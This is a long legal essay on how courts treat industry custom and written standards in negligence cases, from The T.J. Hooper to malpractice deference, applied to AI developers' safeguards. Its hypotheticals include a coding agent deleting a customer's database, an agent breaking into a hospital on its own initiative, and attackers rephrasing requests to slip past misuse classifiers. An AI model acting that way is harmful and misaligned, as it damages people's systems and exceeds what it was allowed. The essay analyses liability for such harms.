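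### A storm off New Jersey

On March 7, 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, heading north, each towing three barges loaded with coal. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on that part of the route, around midnight on March 8. The next day a gale caught them near Atlantic City, too far north to turn back safely. The last barge in each tow began to leak and its pumps failed. The tugs rescued both crews, and the two barges sank on March 10.

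The owners of the coal sued the barge company, the barge company blamed the tugs, and the tugs' owner asked the court to limit its liability. The barges were in poor condition. One was overloaded, and even before the voyage the other had been leaking a foot or more of water a day. The harder question was whether the tugs should have sheltered behind the breakwater.

Four other tugs had left Virginia the same afternoon, each also towing three loaded barges, and all four had gone into harbor. The masters of three of them testified that they had received weather reports by radio. The government broadcast forecasts from Arlington twice a day, and the one on the morning of March 8 predicted that the wind would shift to the east and strengthen. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* also had radios, the one on the *Montrose* homemade, but both belonged to the tugs' masters and did not work properly.

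Judge Coxe tried *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.* in New York and decided it in 1931. Apart from the radio reports, he found nothing that should have warned the masters in time. The barometer had shown only normal movements, and a ring around the moon was not enough by itself. He also found that the other tugs would have kept going without the broadcasts. The negligence charge against the tugs therefore depended entirely on whether they should have had working radios. If they should have, causation was easy to establish, because the master of the *Montrose* admitted that he "certainly" would have gone in if he had heard the reports.

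### Were radios already customary?

No statute required radios on tugs like these. Coxe reasoned that the standard rises as knowledge and equipment improve, particularly when a device of proven worth has become regular equipment. A captain called by the tugs' side testified that 90% of the tugs working along the coast had radios. Coxe acknowledged that many of the sets belonged to the masters, but he found their use so extensive "as to amount almost to a universal practice." In his view, the owner lost because its tugs fell short of the custom.

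On appeal, Judge Learned Hand reached the same result for the Second Circuit in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), but he read the same evidence differently. He counted the companies that supplied radios, whereas Coxe had counted the tugs that had one on board. Hand wrote that it was "not fair to say" that carriers had a general custom of equipping their tugs with radios, because only one line did so. The others relied on their crews to supply them, if they relied on anyone.

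On Hand's reading, most of the trade did not do what the plaintiffs demanded, which gave the owner an argument that would have succeeded under *Titus*. Hand rejected it in the passage that made the case famous. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices." A trade therefore cannot set its own standard of care. Courts make the final decision, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

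The facts did not require so broad a rule. Hand also wrote that there was "no custom at all" about radios, because some tugs had them and some did not. He concluded that when some people in a trade have thought a device necessary, "we may say that they were right, and the others too slack." Neither judge found a trade that universally went without radios. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on frontier AI, describes going without a receiver as common practice at the time. Many people remember the case that way, but the description matches neither opinion.

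Hand held the tugs liable because they were unseaworthy, which is a concept from maritime law and not strictly negligence. Courts have nonetheless cited his passage on lagging trades in negligence and product cases ever since.

### Epstein's rereading

In *The Path to the T. J. Hooper*, Epstein (1992), a law professor and the best-known defender of custom in tort law, reviews the record and the older cases and argues that the case gives poor support to the rule people draw from it. Coxe found that the trade had adopted radio quickly without a court requiring it. A judge who treated custom as conclusive could therefore have followed Coxe and ruled against the tugs, so Hand did not need to claim the power to overrule an entire industry.

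Epstein's history matters to his argument because many of the early cases involved parties who already dealt with each other, such as railroads and their workers. In *Titus*, for example, Mitchell also ruled against the brakeman's side because the man had worked around these cars for months and had kept the job knowing the risk. For Epstein, custom in such relationships shows the terms that both sides accept, and courts should normally enforce it unless the parties agreed otherwise. He makes a weaker claim for custom when a business injures a stranger. In a later reply to Rothman, *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, he still defended custom in a wide range of tort and contract settings.

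Epstein argues persuasively that the facts of *The T.J. Hooper* had little to do with a lagging trade. But his alternative, treating custom as conclusive, still requires a court to judge what a careful firm would do, because the court must first decide how to describe the custom. The two tugs fell short of the custom if it was to have a working radio on board, but they complied with it exactly if it was to let each master bring a radio and look after it himself. Coxe had to choose between these descriptions before he could apply the custom, and he chose the one that made the more sensible rule.

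### The rule today

New York's highest court applied the modern rule in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982). In July 1976 a bathtub enclosure door made of ordinary glass shattered and injured a tenant, Vincent Trimarco. Testimony showed that since at least 1965, landlords installing shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass. Trimarco won a judgment of $240,000, but a sharply divided appeal court threw out his claim, according to Lumen Learning's *Use of Custom*. The highest court held that his evidence was enough for a jury, but it ordered a new trial because the jury had heard about statutes that did not cover the door.

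The court explained that proof of custom has to bear on what was reasonable in all the circumstances. Landlords used safety glass when they were installing a door anyway, but Trimarco's landlord had left an old door in place. The custom showed that safer glass was available and that landlords knew why it was better, but it did not clearly require anyone to replace old doors. The jury could decide whether leaving the old door was reasonable. An AI developer could face the same question if the whole industry puts a new classifier on new models while older models remain in service without it.

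Under section 13 of the Third Restatement of Torts, compliance with custom is evidence that a defendant was not negligent, and a departure from custom "in a way that increases risk" is evidence of negligence. A jury may still find otherwise in either case. Under California's similar standard jury instruction, CACI 413, jurors may consider custom as one factor, but they should also consider whether the custom itself is reasonable.

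This leaves a great deal to the jury. The defendant's lawyer can truthfully argue that the defendant did what everyone in the industry does, and the plaintiff's lawyer can reply that this does not settle whether the defendant was negligent. The judge will tell the jury that both arguments are valid.

Medicine is the main exception. In most states, customary medical practice largely determines whether a doctor was negligent. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), however, Washington's highest court held eye doctors liable for omitting a glaucoma test that their profession did not require for younger patients.

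### When custom deserves trust

If custom is only evidence, jurors need a way to decide how good that evidence is. Economists and lawyers would judge it by who suffers the harm.

Suppose a precaution costs a firm $10 a year per customer and prevents $15 of harm on average. If the harm falls on customers who know about it, they will pay up to $15 more for the safer service. A firm that adopts the precaution gains business, its rivals copy it, and the precaution soon becomes customary. If the harm falls on strangers, customers gain nothing from the precaution and will not pay for it. A firm that adopts it anyway has to raise its price or accept a lower profit, so the custom will be to leave it out. The same can happen when customers bear only part of the harm. If they bear a third, they value the precaution at $5, which is less than the $10 it costs.

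The example assumes that firms don't expect to compensate the strangers. If they did, the precaution would save them $15 for every $10 they spent. The example is a strong argument against the rule in *Titus*, because if compliance with custom were a complete defense, the firms could all omit the precaution and thereby all avoid liability.

Judge Richard Posner relied on this reasoning in *Rodi Yachts v. National Marine* (1993), in which a barge drifted from its mooring and damaged a dock and some boats. The dock's owner was not the barge company's customer, so customers' demands could not be expected to protect the owner. The company's compliance with custom therefore could not settle the case.

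In *The T.J. Hooper* itself, though, most of those at risk had dealings with the tugs' owner. The barge company had a towing contract with the owner and a good reason to prefer tugs that could receive forecasts. The masters had a stronger reason, since they were on board. Radios spread as the theory predicts, and some masters paid for their own.

Even between people who deal with each other, custom deserves trust only if the buyers understand the risk and can go elsewhere. Rothman warns that unequal market power can distort which customs develop and which ones a party manages to prove. The brakemen in *Titus* and *Behymer* knew about the wired blocks and the icy roofs, but that does not mean they could have bargained for something safer. Rothman also notes that many customs develop so that firms can avoid lawsuits or maintain good relationships. Such a practice may be common even if no one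 has found that it prevents harm.

For AI, the theory treats harm to customers differently from harm to strangers. Suppose a coding agent deletes its own customer's database. The customer was paying for the agent, would have paid more for one that asked before deleting files, and could have switched to a rival. What most developers do about deletions is therefore fairly good evidence of reasonable care, at least if customers can tell the products apart. The hospital in the earlier example is a stranger that never chose or paid for the agent, and the subscription price doesn't reflect its losses. If most developers leave out some protection for hospitals, that may show only that hospitals aren't their customers.

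### Precautions that only some firms take

Hand was willing to rely on the practice of a minority of tug owners, which suggests that a party may not need to prove a custom at all. *The Trouble With Negligence* (Abraham, 2001) examines a modern version of the case, in which some tugs carry GPS but there is no custom of doing so. A plaintiff hurt by bad navigation can still introduce evidence that the defendant's tug had no GPS, because GPS is a precaution the defendant could have taken. An owner whose tug did carry GPS can introduce that fact too.

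Abraham argues that custom matters because it changes the jury's task. Without a custom, jurors must find out what the defendant did and then decide for themselves how much care was reasonable. Abraham calls this creating a norm, and calls such cases "unbounded." When a specific custom exists, jurors can compare the defendant's conduct with it. They may reject the custom, but the judge's instruction draws their attention to normal practice, and most juries will probably apply it. A practice that only some firms follow influences juries less.

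Abraham thinks unbounded cases are a serious weakness of negligence law. If four juries heard identical evidence about one accident and split evenly, the courts would have to accept all four verdicts. Firms that cannot predict a verdict are less sure how careful to be, and the parties to a lawsuit find it harder to settle. The problem arises even with familiar activities. The jurors in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, the hay-rick case, were presumably used to hay, but Abraham doubts that their community had a settled view on whether a rick should have a chimney.

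Solomon, writing about juries in tort cases, also questions whether jurors given only a general standard are good at identifying social norms. Solomon proposes rules that would presumptively defer to signs of those norms, including statutes, custom and the market. These rules would give custom more force than it has under the Restatement without going back to *Titus*.

These are good reasons for wanting an anchor, but they do not show that any particular custom is sound. Four juries that apply the same careless custom will reach consistent verdicts, all against the plaintiff. The case for deferring to custom is therefore strongest when the trade's customers bear the harm and weakest when strangers do, even though a jury deciding a stranger's claim about unfamiliar software may need the most help.

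Lawyers in an AI case can also dispute how Abraham's distinction applies. Jurors are still settling a question of fact when the two sides disagree about which of two customs applies, but they are making a rule when there is no custom. The side that expects more sympathy from the jury will therefore want to argue that practice is divided, and the other side will look for a custom.

### How many developers make a custom?

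Suppose five companies sell coding agents comparable to the defendant's, and three of them use a classifier to screen requests for hacking help. Neither Coxe's approach nor Hand's specifies what share of companies must follow a practice before it becomes a custom. In *Trimarco*, the New York court accepted that a practice need not be universal, as long as it is fairly well defined within the same business, so that the defendant either knew of it or was careless not to know.

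Evidence of custom is fragile when there are few companies. With only five, one company's decision changes the share that screens requests by 20 percentage points. The result also depends on whether one counts companies or users. If the two companies without a classifier have most of the users, most companies screen requests but most coding agents in use do not. The hospital would count companies and the developer would count users, and neither method is obviously wrong.

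How a court defines the trade matters just as much. Hand limited his reasoning to tugs towing heavy barges strung out for half a mile, which have little power to maneuver. A court could similarly limit the comparison to agents that can connect to outside networks, since those create the risk. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot make users run a classifier. Including such companies would lower the figure, but their practice reveals little about what a company can do with a model on its own servers.

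The three companies' decisions may not be independent either. In Coxe's account, the captain of one tug that took shelter admitted that he was considerably influenced by seeing two others go in, and another captain had seen three. The four tugs in harbor therefore did not represent four separate judgments about the weather. AI developers watch each other too. If two companies added a classifier because a third had done so, the jury has evidence of only one company's independent judgment. Imitation can still show that a safeguard is affordable, but it is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works.

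The practice also has to be specific. "Developers screen for misuse" may well describe all five companies, including a defendant that screens for weapons but not hacking, but it would not help a jury decide whether to require a particular classifier and threshold for blocking requests. A more exact description will usually fit fewer companies, and for less time. Anthropic, for example, changed its Fable safeguard twice in five months.

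Most trades have had longer than the AI industry to settle on a practice. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, observe that formal AI standards are appearing before there are stable engineering norms or much experience of accidents. Unwritten custom in AI has the same weakness. Captains in 1928, by contrast, could judge the usefulness of forecasts from years of experience with storms.

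To rely on custom, the hospital must prove what rivals did, which may be difficult. Kierans and colleagues describe frontier developers' safety measures and testing as highly opaque. Company policies and surveys of practice may provide some of the missing evidence.

### When only one developer uses the safeguard

Under *Titus*, the hospital would lose if only one rival ran the classifier, because one firm's use of a safeguard is not general use. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, it could still win. Hand read the evidence as showing that only one line supplied its tugs with radios, and the court still held the *Hooper*'s owner liable.

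A lone adopter is useful evidence that the classifier existed, that a company could build it, and that a business could survive while using it. The developer can no longer argue that the precaution was impossible. The adopter also paid for the classifier before the accident, so hindsight did not influence its decision. Hand valued the other captains' decision to take shelter for this reason. He described it as the opinion of impartial experts, formed in the very circumstances and confirmed by what they did.

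Whether the classifier was worth requiring is a separate question. The difference among owners did not by itself show that some were right and the others "too slack," as Hand put it, because the cautious ones might have been wasting their money. His conclusion was sound because he had already explained that a radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and gave great protection. Without those findings, one company's example would have proved very little.

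The lone adopter's reasons may not apply to the defendant either. The adopter may sell mostly to schools, whose staff rarely need to test a network's defenses, while the defendant sells to security firms that do so daily. Or the adopter may have built the classifier as an experiment and be unsure of the results. The defendant's lawyers would want to question the adopter's engineers about this, and what the engineers knew could matter more than the fact of adoption. Parchomovsky and a co-author also warn, in *Torts and innovation* (2008), that tying liability to custom penalizes innovators.

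If no developer used the classifier, the hospital would have to rely on the broadest part of Hand's rule and persuade the jury that the precaution was so plainly necessary that the entire industry was careless to omit it. The hospital could succeed in principle, but a jury would want to know why five companies with large safety teams had all rejected the idea. "They were saving money" is a more convincing explanation for omitting a cheap device with an obvious purpose than for omitting a complicated one.

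### Whether competition makes lagging likely

Hand did not explain why a trade might lag. For AI, Kierans and colleagues suggest that competition encourages companies to advance capabilities quickly at the expense of thorough safety work. They cite other researchers for this claim and do not measure the effect themselves. Under the economic theory of custom, their explanation is plausible for some safeguards and implausible for others.

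Industry custom is likely to lag behind reasonable care on the misuse classifier. Customers put up with its refusals and delays, as the complaints about Fable showed. It mostly protects hospitals and other possible victims, who are not customers and may never learn that a classifier protected them. A company that blocks more requests than its rivals can lose users even if the blocking prevents more harm than it causes. The five companies might all prefer that everyone screen carefully, but none wants to be the only one doing it.

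If competition explains why developers have not customarily used the classifier, the lack of a custom is little evidence of the classifier's value. The jury should then give the developer less credit for having done what its rivals did.

Developers also face pressure to adopt safeguards. Hospitals buy AI products too, and a developer whose agent becomes known for break-ins may lose them as customers. Large companies care about bad publicity and lawsuits. These pressures can make a safeguard common, though possibly because it looks good in litigation, the reason Rothman gives. Anthropic's decision to block fewer requests in Fable 5.2 could reflect pressure from customers, or a classifier that had become better at telling harmless work from attacks. The change would have very different implications for a jury in each case.

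A general tendency to lag also does not prove that the industry lagged on this precaution. If competition led developers to omit ten safeguards, only six of which were worth having, the hospital would still have to show that the classifier was one of the six. Evidence about competition removes a reason for deferring to the industry, but the hospital needs other evidence to show what the industry should have done.

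### A radio and a classifier

It was easy for a court to require radios because nobody disputed that they received the Arlington broadcasts. The forecasts were imperfect. The evening report of March 8 predicted "fresh to strong" winds, but the gale blew at forty to fifty miles an hour for five hours or more. Even so, a captain who had heard an uncertain forecast was better placed than one who had heard none. He could ignore it if he disagreed, and if he sheltered behind the breakwater from a storm that never came, he lost one night.

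A radio provides information, whereas a classifier blocks requests, including some from people who are trying to protect other hospitals. Unlike a storm, an attacker can also respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, so a classifier that catches most attacks in a test may catch fewer in use. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* could testify about what they would have done with a forecast, but the hospital is unlikely to get similar testimony from its attacker.

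These differences weaken the inference from divided practice. When everyone agrees on what a device does, a firm that goes without it has probably decided not to spend the money, and "too slack" is a fair description. When experts disagree about whether a device does more good than harm, a firm may go without it because it judged the same evidence differently. Two companies without a classifier might differ in this way. Their internal documents could show each company's reason, and a company that tested a classifier and found that it blocked too much legitimate work is in a much better position than one that never investigated.

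Even if the hospital proves a custom, Section 13 of the Restatement counts a departure from it against a defendant only if the departure increased the risk, which the parties dispute. Proof that all the other companies used the classifier would make the hospital's argument more credible, but the jury would still have to decide whether the classifier made people safer overall.

Some AI precautions are more like the radio. For example, a developer can limit which outside systems an agent can reach. If the limit works and blocks access to a hospital's systems, the agent cannot break into them. The protective effect is clear, though people may disagree about how much useful work the limit prevents. If several rivals had such a limit and the defendant did not, Hand's reasoning would apply almost as strongly as it did to the tugs. It would also apply to a developer that had installed the limit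 but let it stop working, since the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* both carried radios that did not work.

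## Deferring to professional judgment when experts disagree

A doctor sued for negligence can argue that other doctors do the same thing, a defense that failed for the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper*. Jurors in an ordinary negligence case may decide that a whole trade is careless, but in a malpractice case, which is a negligence claim against a professional, American courts have traditionally had them decide only whether the doctor departed from accepted practice. A Washington surgeon who removed a gall bladder by a recognized method therefore won in 1945, although the patient suffered serious complications.

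Peizer's *Physicians and Surgeons—Malpractice—Court Disregard for the Standard of the Profession* (1975) gives two reasons why courts defer to doctors' professional judgment. Laypeople usually can't evaluate a doctor's technical choices, and a bad result may prejudice them. Courts also seemed to assume that doctors' customs come from concern for patients, whereas profit often determines the customs of a business.

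Under this rule the plaintiff normally needs a medical expert to tell the jury what accepted practice was. Peizer describes two exceptions. Jurors may reject the custom if medical experts call it inadequate, or if the carelessness is obvious to anyone. For example, surgeons who left a sponge inside a patient could lose even if they proved that their colleagues also relied on nurses to count the sponges.

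### Following one respectable school

A practice can count as accepted even if most professionals do not follow it. Choi (2024) explains in *AI Malpractice* that a doctor can defend a choice that most colleagues disfavor if it belongs to a recognized minority school of thought. Jurors do not choose between the schools.

The best-known statement of this defense comes from an English case, *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). In 1954 a psychiatric patient named John Bolam underwent electroconvulsive therapy, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors gave a muscle relaxant to prevent such injuries, while others avoided it because it carried a small risk of death. The judge told the jury that a doctor who follows a practice accepted by a responsible body of medical opinion is not negligent merely because another body of opinion disagrees. The jury found for the hospital.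 The relaxant resembles a misuse classifier in that competent people disagreed about whether the precaution did more good than harm.

On its own, the *Bolam* test might excuse any practice that enough qualified people would vouch for. The House of Lords addressed this problem in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in the hospital with breathing trouble in January 1984. A doctor failed to come when a nurse called, and Patrick later suffered a cardiac arrest and catastrophic brain damage. The doctor said she would not have put in a breathing tube even if she had come, so the court had to decide whether that choice would have been negligent. Five experts testified that any competent doctor would have used the tube, and three disagreed.

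The hospital won in *Bolitho*, but Lord Browne-Wilkinson wrote that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion that has no logical basis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion they can defend. He added that judges will very seldom be right to call a competent expert's genuine view unreasonable. Judges therefore have a limited power to examine the reasoning behind a practice, but they need not decide which body of expert opinion is better.

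### The glaucoma test

The Washington Supreme Court went much further in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling first saw her eye doctors in 1959 and returned repeatedly in the 1960s with problems they attributed to her contact lenses. In October 1968 they measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma, which she had probably had for ten years. She was 32 and had lost her peripheral vision and much of her central vision.

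Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40. About one in 25,000 people under 40 had the disease, compared with two or three in 100 people over 40. A jury found for the doctors, but the court reversed and declared them negligent as a matter of law, quoting Holmes and Hand on custom. It said the test was simple, harmless and "relatively inexpensive," and involved no judgment.

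The court did not give the test's price or calculate whether screening was worth the cost. If each test had cost $10, finding one case among 25,000 patients would have cost $250,000, before any repeat tests or follow-up of false alarms, though that might still be worth paying to save someone's sight. Eye doctors also disputed the technical grounds on which the court had partly relied to overrule their profession. According to Peizer, they pointed out that the instrument can scratch the cornea, that some people with high pressure do not have glaucoma, and that some people with glaucoma have normal pressure.

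Justice Utter agreed with the result but was uneasy about calling these doctors careless. He thought the court was choosing which of two blameless parties should bear the loss, which is closer to strict liability than to negligence.

Doctors went to the legislature, and according to a House committee report, a 1975 bill was meant to restore the law as it stood before *Helling*. The original draft referred to the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession, but the final version said "possessed." In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the Washington Supreme Court relied on that word to hold that the *Helling* rule had survived, since eye doctors possessed the skill to run simple tests. Two justices thought this reading defeated the statute's obvious purpose.

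A second statute from the same period called for the care of a "reasonably prudent" provider. In *Harris v. Groth* (1983), the Washington Supreme Court found that legislators had seen a draft saying "average" and had chosen different words. It held that what doctors do is only some evidence of reasonable care, although patients still usually need an expert witness. The legislature has kept the phrase, so the outlier has lasted in Washington. Choi cites Philip Peters, who argued in 2000 that deference to medical custom was gradually weakening elsewhere too.

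### How X-rays became expected

Courts can change a profession's customs even when they defer to them. Hurwitz and Lu, drawing on the historian Tal Golan, describe how this happened with X-rays. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated the technique in 1895, and many doctors at first thought it more of a toy than a useful tool. But judges began admitting X-ray photographs in evidence in 1897, because jurors would otherwise have had to decide injury cases without seeing the bone. Writers then advised surgeons to use X-rays in difficult cases, even if mainly for the surgeon's "own protection," and the technique soon became standard practice.

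The lawsuits made it risky for a doctor to have no X-ray when a patient's lawyer might have one, even without proof that X-rays improved treatment. Something similar could happen with AI safeguards that leave a record, such as pre-release test reports and activity logs. Developers might adopt them because they look good in court, and under a malpractice standard the resulting custom would then bind everyone. X-rays also turned out to be very useful in medicine, but a test report that nobody uses to change a model would not be useful.

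Even an established technique isn't required in every case. In 1951 the Washington court held that a doctor had followed accepted practice although he did not X-ray an ankle after putting it in a cast.

### Choi's case for an AI malpractice standard

Choi, a professor of law and computer science, asks whether people who build AI models should have the same protection as doctors. His test is based on the work, not the worker's status. Under his test, courts should defer to an occupation's customs if practitioners must rely on judgment because the science is uncertain, that uncertainty makes some bad results inevitable, and society needs the service anyway. Without deference, jurors would too readily blame a competent practitioner for a loss that was bound to happen to someone, and a vital service might suffer.

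The first premise is only partly true of AI. Before training a neural network, developers choose its structure and its hyperparameters, the settings that control how it learns. A network that learns too slowly never masters the task, while one that learns too quickly does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. No theory predicts the best settings, and trying every combination is impractical, so developers rely on trial and error. But Choi finds that they mostly choose from a narrow range of options that have worked before, and that software increasingly tunes the settings for them.

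Data work also takes some judgment, such as deciding how to label examples or how far to alter them to make more, but much of it is routine. Testing leaves the least room for deference because a developer can hold back part of its data, run the model on it and count the errors. This gives a court more objective evidence of care than tests of ordinary software do. Choi acknowledges that these measurements often overstate how well a model will do in the real world and work poorly for open-ended output.

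He has little doubt about the second premise. A model is an approximation, so even competent work will sometimes produce harmful errors.

In 2024, Choi did not think AI met the third premise, because he did not consider AI services essential. He compared them to early aviation, which American law treated as abnormally dangerous because aircraft were hard to control, crashes were serious and flying was not yet a common or essential way to travel. He therefore recommended strict liability in the short term. As society came to depend on AI, courts would move to the malpractice standard for matters on which experts could not agree. In a later essay, he was more willing to apply that standard immediately, writing that customary care is "arguably" the better fit while practices are changing so fast.

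When experts agree on a baseline, Choi would return to ordinary reasonable care. Deference makes sense only if nobody can evaluate the practitioner's choice objectively. Once experts can explain what competent work requires and how to check it, jurors can judge an AI developer much as they would a builder. Courts have already withdrawn professional deference from architects and engineers in this way.

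Choi's examples are mostly about building a model, but many of the safeguards in dispute come later. His distinction might apply to a misuse classifier, for example. Developers can measure how many hacking requests it catches in a standard test, but setting the threshold for blocking requires judgment, so a single safeguard could fall under both standards.

### Whether AI developers resemble doctors

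The obvious objection is that anyone can call themselves an AI developer. Hurwitz and Lu note that the professional standard most often applies to self-regulating professions. A careless doctor can be held liable and also lose their license, but computer science has no equivalent. Choi replies that courts created the malpractice rule when medicine and law had little prestige and no settled system of education, so licenses and degrees can't justify it. He also does not want a special rule for elites.

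The history is good evidence against the claim that the law requires licensing before courts can defer to a profession, but weaker evidence that deference is safe without licensing. If courts stop second-guessing an occupation's customs, someone else has to remove its worst members, and nobody has that job in AI. A court would also have to decide who belongs to the profession before it could identify a respectable school within it. Choi thinks this is easier in a small field, which may describe frontier developers but not everyone who modifies an open model.

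Hurwitz and Lu describe a contrasting case. Representatives of medical device makers sometimes stand in the operating room and advise the surgeon. Because they have no medical license, it is hard to justify judging them as doctors. Yet they may know more about the device than the surgeon does, and the ordinary negligence standard would leave jurors to make sense of the device themselves. AI developers are in much the same position.

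The lack of a patient relationship is a more serious problem. A patient chooses a doctor, can ask questions and is the person the treatment is meant to help. The hospital in the coding-agent example is a stranger to the developer. If courts defer because they believe professionals form their customs with the injured person's welfare in mind, that reason doesn't extend to the hospital. Choi would not require a relationship, because he rejects any definition of a profession based on one and regards public trust as something the malpractice rule helps to produce, not something an occupation must have first. But his argument doesn't give a stranger any reason to accept the developers' own view of how much risk is tolerable.

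Deference would also do little about a field that is careless as a whole. Choi concedes that professionals may protect one another through a "conspiracy of silence," and asks whether the AI field should govern itself when many of its leading figures doubt that it can. In the later essay, he answers that experts would have to testify in court about what developers really do, and that obviously unacceptable practices would be negligent even without expert testimony. These are real limits, but the second covers only errors as obvious as a surgeon leaving a sponge in a patient, such as a developer building a classifier and never switching it on. Courts would still defer to a plausible custom that omits a useful but complicated safeguard.

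These objections stem from a disagreement about what uncertainty implies. Choi treats it as the reason to defer, because jurors know even less than the experts. But custom in such a new field rests on little experience, so a court has to choose between experts and jurors who are both poorly placed to judge. A review like the one in *Bolitho* seems the best compromise, since it requires developers to show that they weighed the risks but doesn't require a jury to resolve the scientific dispute.

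### The coding agent under each standard

Suppose again that three of five comparable companies screen requests for hacking help and two, like the defendant developer, do not. Under ordinary reasonable care, the hospital can argue that the three were right, and the jury may agree. Under the malpractice standard, the developer needs an expert to testify that competent developers accept either approach, and the expert can easily support this by pointing to the two companies that don't screen. The jury could then have to find for the developer even if it thought screening was plainly better.

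A judge applying *Bolitho* would ask why the two companies went without the precaution. The defense would succeed if they had tested one and rejected it because of the results, but if they went without it only to keep customers, their practice might have no logical basis as a judgment about safety.

The malpractice standard can also be harsher than reasonable care. If all five companies used the classifier and the defendant relied on a new kind of monitoring instead, jurors applying the reasonable care standard could decide that the monitoring was just as good. Under the malpractice standard, departing from custom would itself be the breach unless the defendant could show that its method had respectable support, and a company that has just invented its method may not be able to show that. Choi is right that the malpractice standard is neither higher nor lower in general.

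If none of the five used it, the hospital would need a court willing to follow *Helling*. The classifier is a poor candidate for such a ruling because its effects are disputed. A limit on which outside systems the agent can reach is closer to the pressure test in that case.

The two standards differ most when the agent breaks in on its own initiative and no known safeguard would have stopped it. Under ordinary negligence, the hospital can argue that the developer should not have released the agent at all. That argument is very unlikely to succeed under the malpractice standard if every respectable developer releases similar agents.

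Under Choi's scheme, the parties would first have to argue over which standard applies, and that would depend on whether experts agree. A developer that wanted deference would only need to show that experts disagree. If independent experts are as scarce as Ramakrishnan fears, those who testify to the disagreement may often come from companies that benefit from it.

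## Published standards, company policies and what AI developers actually do

American courts generally let both sides in a negligence case show the jury a written standard, but they seldom let it decide the outcome. The hospital could use a document describing good practice to point to the part the developer ignored, without having to prove what rival companies do in private. A developer that had followed the document could show it to the same jury.

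Hurwitz and Lu studied how courts have treated standards in lawsuits over technology. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near words such as "liability," then read the results to find decisions that discussed a standard in substance. They found 107 cases, on subjects from ladders and forklifts to power lines. Their main finding is that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive and rarely treat noncompliance as enough by itself to establish liability.

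They admit that the collection is not comprehensive and is too small for statistical work. They give no counts, so "almost never" is their reading of the cases, not a measured rate. A search of reported decisions also misses disputes in which compliance was so convincing that nobody sued. ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey from their outline and case summaries. They had it check for invented citations, but some errors remain, including a footnote that merges a Pennsylvania case and a New York case into one that does not exist. The finding is still credible because it agrees with the ordinary rule on custom and the opinions in two of their main examples support it.

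### A sailboat and a power line

On a September evening in 2017, Michael Saunders took his sailboat into the Lost Channel, a side branch of the Grand River in Michigan. The boat's mast, thirty feet high, hit a power line that Consumers Energy had put up across the channel in 1940. The line hung at about twenty-eight feet, and no sign or buoy warned of it. An electric arc from the line severely burned his face, hands and arms.

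Saunders sued the utility in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan. Since 1977, the industry's standard, the National Electrical Safety Code, had set minimum heights for lines over water, with much higher minimums for water "suitable for sailing." The code did not define that phrase, and an official interpretation left it to the designer's judgment. Saunders's expert thought the channel was suitable and calculated a minimum of 41.3 feet, while the company's expert thought it was not and calculated slightly over 17 feet.

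In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy Company* (2022), the judge, sitting without a jury, preferred the expert who had visited the channel and watched boats use it. He found that the line had violated the code for decades, but he treated the violation as evidence of carelessness, not proof. He weighed it with the lack of warnings and the company's failure to check the line's height when it replaced a pole in 1988.

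The judge cited *Schultz v. Consumers Power* (1993), an earlier case against the same utility. The utility had met the code's requirements five times over, but the Michigan Supreme Court held that compliance did not settle whether it had taken due care.

An AI standard that calls for "appropriate" safeguards will cause the same kind of argument as "suitable for sailing." The experts may disagree even more about AI, because a judge can visit a river but can't inspect an AI system's safeguards as easily.

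### The checklist

Hurwitz and Lu use their cases to derive seven questions that help predict how a court will treat a standard. One is what kind of claim the plaintiff has brought. A standard bears directly on how careful the defendant was in a negligence case, but some courts exclude it in strict products liability cases. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court did so in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), reasoning that evidence of compliance draws attention from the product to its maker's conduct. A developer with a safety certificate might therefore be able to show it to a Pennsylvania jury on a negligence claim but not on a strict liability claim about the model's design.

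Courts also consider what a party is using a standard to prove. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal court in Maryland allowed experts to testify that a company had promoted its compliance with certain standards without testing for it. The plaintiff used the standards to show that the company's claims were unreliable. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla cited an engineering society's definitions of automation levels to show that its system needed a driver's full attention.

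A standard's origin affects how much a court trusts it. Tulsie Bhoodai was working on a paper-bag machine in Georgia in 2018 when the rollers pulled his hand under a guard and badly injured three fingers. The gap under the guard was 52.4 millimeters, and his expert said it should have been 20 under a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The machine's German manufacturer wanted the judge to keep ISO standards out of the trial as irrelevant.

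In *Bhoodai v. Garant-Maschinenhandel GmbH et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia refused to tell jurors that violating an ISO standard was automatically a breach, but it let them treat the standard as "one of the factors." The court noted that technical committees draft ISO's standards and that at least 75% of the voting national bodies must approve them. The manufacturer had certified that its machine met the standard.

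Other standards are easier to challenge because of who wrote them. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), a Wisconsin court noted concerns that the committee behind a voluntary standard did not represent a broad range of those affected. A plaintiff could raise the same objection to best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies support.

A standard also has to apply to the defendant. A federal court in Maine thought a workplace training rule was poor evidence that a machine operator had been careless, because the rule was for employers (*Brown v. Crown Equipment*, 2006). With AI products, one company often trains the model, another builds an application and a third uses it, so lawyers will argue about which of them a given standard covers.

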